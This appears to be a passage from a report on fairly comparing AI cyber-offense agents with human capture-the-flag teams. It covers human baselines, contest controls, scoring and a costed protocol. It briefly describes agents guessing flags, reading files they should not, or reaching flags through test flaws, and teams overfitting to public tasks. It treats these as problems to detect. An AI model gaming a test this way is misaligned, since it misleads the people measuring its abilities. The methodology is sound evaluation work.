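An agent looks better when the people it is compared with are weak or bored. The 41 people in the campus study each received $10 for taking part in an event that lasted about 24.5 hours, or about 41 cents an hour. They had come to play anyway, so the payment may not have mattered. But $10 wouldn't persuade a professional to give up a weekend, and it gave nobody a reason to keep trying overnight.

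Paying professionals by the hour, with a bonus for each flag, would fix much of this. Organisers also need to check experience before the event, because people often misjudge their own skill. Choosing the human baseline after the event gives researchers too much freedom. Petrov and Volkov show that their time horizon for agents at Cyber Apocalypse changes with the share of top human teams they count as experts, though it stays within the same order of magnitude.

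*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers who have a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. The same list would work just as well for capture-the-flag contests.

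Organisers also need to strictly define and record how many teams seriously tried, since that is the best denominator for a ranking. Xi and colleagues counted a CSAW team as taking part even if it had only posted a message in the contest's chat. Counting every team that opened at least one challenge would be better, with the other totals given as well.

### Whether the flag was earned

Agents sometimes guess a flag or find it in a file they shouldn't have. One AI entrant at AI vs. Humans spent part of its 17 hours of preparation rewriting prompts to stop the model from guessing flags based on the challenge's theme.

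Organisers can stop guessed flags and flags copied from other teams from working by keeping the flag on their own server and giving every entrant a different random one. They still have to read the logs, because an agent might reach the right flag through a flaw in the test. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* describes CTFJudge, which uses a language model to assess an agent's log step by step. A model can sort hundreds of logs quickly, but people should check the doubtful cases and a random sample of the ones it passed. Human teams should be ready to explain their solutions too.

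### HalCTF and AgentCTF

Two contests for machines show how organisers can build these controls into the platform. HalCTF, the AI Village's contest at DEF CON in August 2026, tried to remove differences in money and hardware. AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview*, which set out the rules before the event, explains what happened to an entry:

1. A team of up to five people built an agent and uploaded it, or chose the organisers' own basic agent.
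2. The agent waited in a queue and then ran for a limited time in a sealed environment, with no internet connection.
3. It could contact only a local relay, which passed on its requests to the challenge and to one shared model service. Teams could not bring their own access to an outside model.
4. The team could watch the agent's output but could not send it anything. The platform logged everything the agent did.

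This setup controls human help, web access, hardware and the choice of models better than any of the contests with human players did. The number of attempts was less equal, because teams could submit as many runs as the shared queue allowed.

HalCTF's scoring gave smaller models a bonus, penalized larger ones, and deducted points from runs that used an unusually large number of tokens. Suppose the bonus and penalty were both 20%. An agent on a small model that solved four 500-point challenges would score 2,400, while one on a large model that solved five would score 2,000. That is a good rule for rewarding efficient design, but it makes the ranking a poor estimate of what AI can do at its best.

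The organisers' basic agent may be the most useful tool for later comparisons. If the same agent with the same model solves five challenges one year and ten the next, the challenges have probably become easier. Within one contest, it is a baseline for measuring how much a team's harness added.

*AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), a contest run by UC Berkeley's RDI research centre, addressed a different problem, developers tuning their agents to the test. Teams built agents to exploit publicly known flaws in AI software. Each agent had 15 minutes and $10 of model credit per task. The organisers released ten tasks for practice, kept ten hidden, and reran every entry themselves.

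The published results include each leading team's average score over all 20 tasks and over the ten public ones. Doubling the overall average and subtracting the public average gives the team's average on the ten hidden tasks.

| Team | Official place | All 20 tasks | Public tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 1 | 4.35 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Lyraix AI | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 3 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
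| SafeAI | 4 | 3.65 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Hestia | 5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

DeoGaze scored highest of the five on the tasks it could practise on and second-lowest on the hidden tasks. Much of the drop probably comes from tuning rather than from harder hidden tasks, since Lyraix AI scored the same on both sets. Lyraix AI would have won if only the hidden tasks had counted. With just ten hidden tasks, though, luck could also have produced a gap of 0.3.

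The organisers took the hidden tasks from published flaws, so the tasks may not have been new to the models. The test would have been stricter if the organisers had written new hidden tasks and ranked teams on those alone.

### How much twenty challenges can show

Even a perfectly controlled contest has only so many challenges. If an agent solves 19 of 20, its solve rate is 95%, but on a different set of 20 similar challenges it might have solved 17. A confidence interval gives the range of true solve rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method for a 95% interval is

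(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed solve rate, n is the number of challenges and z is 1.96. For 19 of 20 it gives 76% to 99%. (The simpler textbook formula gives 85% to 105%, which is impossible.) An agent that solved 95 of 100 challenges would have an interval of 89% to 98%.

Repeated runs don't narrow the confidence interval for an agent's success rate as much as they seem to. Suppose an agent tries each of 20 challenges five times, always solves the same 19 and never solves the other. It has 95 successes in 100 attempts, but it has faced only 20 challenges, so the right interval is close to the wider one for 19 successes in 20 attempts. Repeated runs show how reliable the agent is on those challenges.

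Two entrants that attempt the same challenges can be compared more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Challenges that both solve or both fail don't show which is better. Suppose an agent solves 16 of 20 challenges and a human team solves 10 of the same 20. The comparison then depends on the challenges that only one of them solved.

| | Both solve | Only the agent | Only the team | Neither | Probability of a split this uneven by luck |
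|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent solves everything the team does | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3% |
| Each solves some that the other can't | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 15% |

The probabilities come from the exact McNemar test. If the agent and the team were equally good, each challenge that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. With six such challenges, the agent would win all of them 1 time in 64, and one side or the other would win all of them 1 time in 32, or about 3%. A split at least as lopsided as nine to three would happen by luck about 15% of the time.

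Researchers usually call a result significant if the probability of equally skilled entrants producing one at least as lopsided is below 5%. If one entrant solves five challenges that the other misses, and the reverse never happens, that probability is 6%, so two entrants have to differ on at least six challenges for the result to be significant. At AI vs. Humans, the best agent solved 19 challenges and the top human teams solved all 20. A difference of one challenge can decide a contest, but it is too small to show that those teams would do better on the next 20.

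*NeutronGym* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design scientific instruments, publishes both the probability and the counts of tasks that only one side solved. This is good practice because readers can see how few tasks a conclusion depends on.

Testing many agents also raises the chance of a false positive. If 12 agents were each exactly as good as the people and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looked significantly different would be up to 46%. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, uses Holm's correction for this. With 12 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be no higher than about 0.4% (5% divided by 12), the next no higher than about 0.45% (5% divided by 11), and so on. After correction, none of the survey's six comparisons between two versions of a model was significant.

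The average gap in solve rate per challenge is a better measure for comparing one agent with a whole field of people. If 80% of the agent's runs and 50% of the human teams solve a challenge, the gap is 30 percentage points. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares agents using the same kind of task-by-task difference, and notes that this cancels out task difficulty and so narrows the interval. That paper treats its tasks as fixed and resamples only the runs, so its intervals don't account for the choice of tasks. Researchers who want to generalize to future challenges should resample the challenges as well.

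### A complete protocol

The following design would compare autonomous agents with experienced human teams on new Jeopardy challenges, with separate results for equal working conditions and for the agent's best effort.

1. Before anyone sees the challenges, publish the question, the entrants, the budgets and the main measure, which is the average gap per challenge.
2. Commission 40 new challenges in six categories from authors who won't compete or run agents. Have two other people solve each one, with one of them working inside the agent's environment.
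3. Recruit 20 teams of three with checked experience. Pay them by the hour, with a bonus for each flag.
4. Have them play in person for two eight-hour days, without AI, using their usual tools.
5. Choose three agents in advance. Give their developers a separate set of practice challenges, then freeze the harnesses, and have the organisers do all the runs.
6. Run each agent on the whole board five times with three copies working for 16 hours, like a human team. Then run it five more times with a copy on every challenge and no time limit. Cap each attempt at 50 million tokens in both cases.
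7. Send the people and the agents through the same web filter, and allow both the same number of flag submissions.
8. Give every entrant its own random flags. Log all human help, and record the hours, tokens and cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones.
9. Check the logs behind every flag, and have human teams explain theirs.
10. Count every team that opened a challenge. Report all the runs, with refusals shown separately and results at several smaller budgets.

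The cost estimate below uses AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and two items from a sample contest budget that Debono published. All other inputs are assumptions, including the rate of $100 an hour for skilled people.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing challenges | 40 × 20 hours × $100 | $80,000 |
| Paying the players | 60 people × 16 hours × $100 | $96,000 |
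| Flag bonuses | Debono's figure for prizes | $4,000 |
| Agent attempts | 3 agents × 40 challenges × 10 runs × $10 | $12,000 |
| Reading logs | 100 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Room, food and travel | 60 people × $250 | $15,000 |
| Servers | Debono's figure for infrastructure | $1,000 |
| Total | | $218,000 |

About 85% of the total is people's time, so the total depends mostly on the hourly rate and falls to $125,000 at $50 an hour. The agents account for less than 6%, which helps explain why researchers measure agents much more often than people. Debono's sample budget is only $5,000, because volunteers write the challenges and the players aren't paid.

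Even at that price, the result would be fairly rough. If an agent beat 18 of the 20 human teams, the 95% interval for the share of similar teams it could beat would be 70% to 97%.

A cheaper option is to take an in-person contest that already bans AI and run the agents privately on the same challenges before anyone publishes solutions. LakeCTF's final had about 20 challenges and ten teams. Running three agents five times each on that many challenges would cost around $3,000, plus the time to read the logs. But the researchers would have to accept the organisers' challenges and rules. The result would also be imprecise, because if an agent beat nine of the ten teams, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar teams it would beat would run from 60% to 98%.
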